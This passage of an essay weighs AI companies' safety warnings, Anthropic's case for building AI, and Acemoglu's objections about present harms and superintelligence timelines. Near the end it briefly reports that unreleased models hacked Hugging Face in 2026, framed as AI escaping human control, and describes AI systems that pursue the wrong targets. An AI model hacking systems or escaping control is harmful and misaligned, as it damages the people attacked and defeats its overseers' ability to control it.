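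Employees at Anthropic and OpenAI have now given such warnings. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, November 2026) cites more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates. They said many employees no longer believed the strongest unreleased models could be released safely. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models altogether. Employees also told Mills they feared executives would choose profits over safety.

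These warnings deserve more weight than an advertisement, because the employees know the models and could lose a good deal if their employers slowed down. But they deserve somewhat less weight than a reader of the table might give them, because anonymity protects people from losing their jobs, and employees who disagree with their managers have more reason to call a journalist than those who are content. The views of two dozen people also can't show what most employees at two large companies think.

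Anthropic is the clearest case of a company that warns about AI while building it. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, acknowledges that people have accused the company of hype and of trying to shape regulation for its own benefit. He replies that refusing to build AI would deprive people of its benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian governments, while building it too fast would be reckless. Anthropic therefore chose a "middle way", hoping to show that a careful company can succeed commercially, so that others would compete with it on safety.

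The first part of this defence depends on what would have happened without Anthropic. If other companies would have built equally powerful AI at the same time and with less care, its participation probably made the world safer. If its success drew in more investment and pushed its rivals to move faster, it may have increased the danger. Outsiders can't easily tell which happened, and the company has an obvious reason to prefer the first account. Almost any developer could make the same defence, since each can believe it is more careful than the others.

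Amodei called for a slowdown in September, days after an employee quit over safety concerns, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Calls For AI Slowdown* (2026). Anthropic had already given a reason for not stopping alone. In a statement quoted in Downes (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier*, the company said that a pause by one laboratory "would change who the front-runner is" without producing the wider public discussion that was needed. This is plausible, but any single company could use the same argument to justify carrying on.

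Both companies also answered the reports of dissent. OpenAI told Mills it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us", and that it had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security. A delay that costs money is better evidence of sincerity than an essay, but outsiders would need to know how long this one lasted and how much it cost.

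Motives matter most when a company recommends a remedy. A slowdown that applied equally to everyone would probably reduce risk, but it would also preserve the lead of the companies now in front. Some people Mills spoke to favoured keeping the most capable AI inside the leading companies and selling limited access to it. That might prevent misuse by outsiders, but it would also give a few companies the exclusive control that Duncan fears. Anthropic itself said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

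It therefore makes sense to trust a company more when its proposal would reduce its power. A company that wants expensive licences for all developers may be sincere, but the licences would also keep out smaller competitors. A company that agrees to let independent inspectors halt its training runs has much less to gain. The test is imperfect because a sensible rule might also benefit the company that proposed it. Such a rule needs better support from people who won't benefit.

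### Present harms and the charge of futility

Acemoglu accepts more of the wisdom gap argument than most of its critics do. In *The right way to worry*, his 2021 review of Ord's *The Precipice*, he agreed that society has probably grown no wiser since the first nuclear weapons. But he was sceptical of Ord's hope of helping to close the gap, writing, "I see no evidence that this is really feasible". He pointed out that Europeans had supposedly been growing more civilised for centuries when the German chemist Fritz Haber enthusiastically developed poison gas for the First World War.

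Haber is a good example of brilliance without wisdom, but his case does not show that the gap is impossible to close, because governments have since made slow and incomplete progress against chemical weapons. In 1993 they agreed to ban the weapons completely, and by 2023 the members of the treaty had destroyed all the stockpiles they had declared. However, the ban came 78 years after the first large gas attack, and Syria still used nerve gas against its own people.

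Acemoglu's pessimism also fits badly with the end of his review, where he says that "we are not helpless" and that public pressure could make governments and companies deal with the harm AI already does. If so, the public can close at least part of the gap. And if he were right that people can't become wiser, that would be a reason to limit dangerous technology rather than to stop worrying about it.

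Acemoglu also argued that public attention is limited, that present harms are visible and treatable, and that superintelligence was unlikely to arrive soon. He therefore wanted people to talk less about "improbable tail risks" and more about automation, misinformation and surveillance. He accused Ord of putting the reduction of existential risk above every other goal, which he said would require people to enslave most of humanity for several centuries if doing so made extinction much less likely.

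The New York Review of Books makes a related complaint, that people who fully accepted this reasoning might never be allowed to stop making sacrifices. Halving a constant risk of one in six per century would raise humanity's expected survival time from about six centuries to twelve, a gain of six. Halving it again would add twelve more. Humanity would therefore have more to gain from further sacrifice as it became safer.

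These are serious objections to the view that only the distant future matters, but the wisdom gap argument doesn't depend on that view. The same review calls Ord's practical proposals reasonable and not terribly expensive. Believing that the world should spend as much on preventing its own destruction as on ice cream doesn't require approving of slavery.

The claim that existential risk distracts people from present harms is partly factual, and Swoboda and colleagues found it "largely unsupported". In 2024, for example, California's governor signed several laws against deepfakes and other present problems but vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest AI models. Interest in AI ethics also grew or held steady while talk of extinction increased. But this evidence is about public attention in general, and a small regulator that assigns its only AI expert to bioweapons may still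 have nobody left to examine biased hiring software.

The blogger Scott Alexander made a simpler reply to a similar article by Acemoglu. He objected in Astral Codex Ten's *Contra Acemoglu On...Oh God, We're Doing This Again, Aren't We?* that present problems are no evidence against future ones. That is true, but it doesn't refute Acemoglu's review of Ord, which relies on attention being limited and superintelligence being unlikely.

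The harms Acemoglu lists are also related to the wisdom gap. Misinformation makes it harder for citizens to understand a danger, and surveillance makes it harder for them to resist a reckless government. In an article that MIT News quotes, he called AI "one of the gravest threats that humanity has ever faced", mainly because it could undermine people's ability to learn, experiment and share knowledge. If he is right, work on these present harms would also protect humanity's wisdom, so people who worry about extinction should support it.

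In 2021, Acemoglu thought superintelligence was unlikely "anytime soon". Five years later it doesn't exist, but his confidence looks misplaced. Mills reports that even the leading companies' unreleased models don't yet far surpass people in virtually every field, though recent advances have shocked the researchers who built them. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reports that some experts think superintelligence could arrive as early as 2027.

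Acemoglu previously treated AI that escapes human control as a remote possibility. In 2026, unreleased models hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Acemoglu now takes such incidents seriously but attributes them to what he calls "distorted intelligence". He thinks AI companies' training methods produce brittle systems that pursue the wrong targets, and that these systems will malfunction more often as people demand more of them. Gans replies that an AI can be both distorted and superintelligent, and that AI safety researchers have traditionally feared this combination. Acemoglu's new proposal to confine AI to safe uses is stricter than much of what those researchers have asked for.

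The evidence on jobs is more mixed. In 2021 Acemoglu warned that automation was already displacing workers and might leave large parts of the workforce without jobs. In a July 2026 essay, translated on Huxiu as *阿西莫格鲁：AI不会迅速取代多数工作，应以员工为中心而非全面自动化*, he argued that AI would be able to replace people completely in less than 5 percent of work over the next ten years. He added that AI's benefits had not yet appeared in productivity statistics, which is consistent with his earlier complaint that companies were pursuing the wrong kind of automation. But the ten years have barely begun, and he assumes that AI will remain too unreliable to take over whole jobs. In 2021 he made a similar assumption about the pace of AI.
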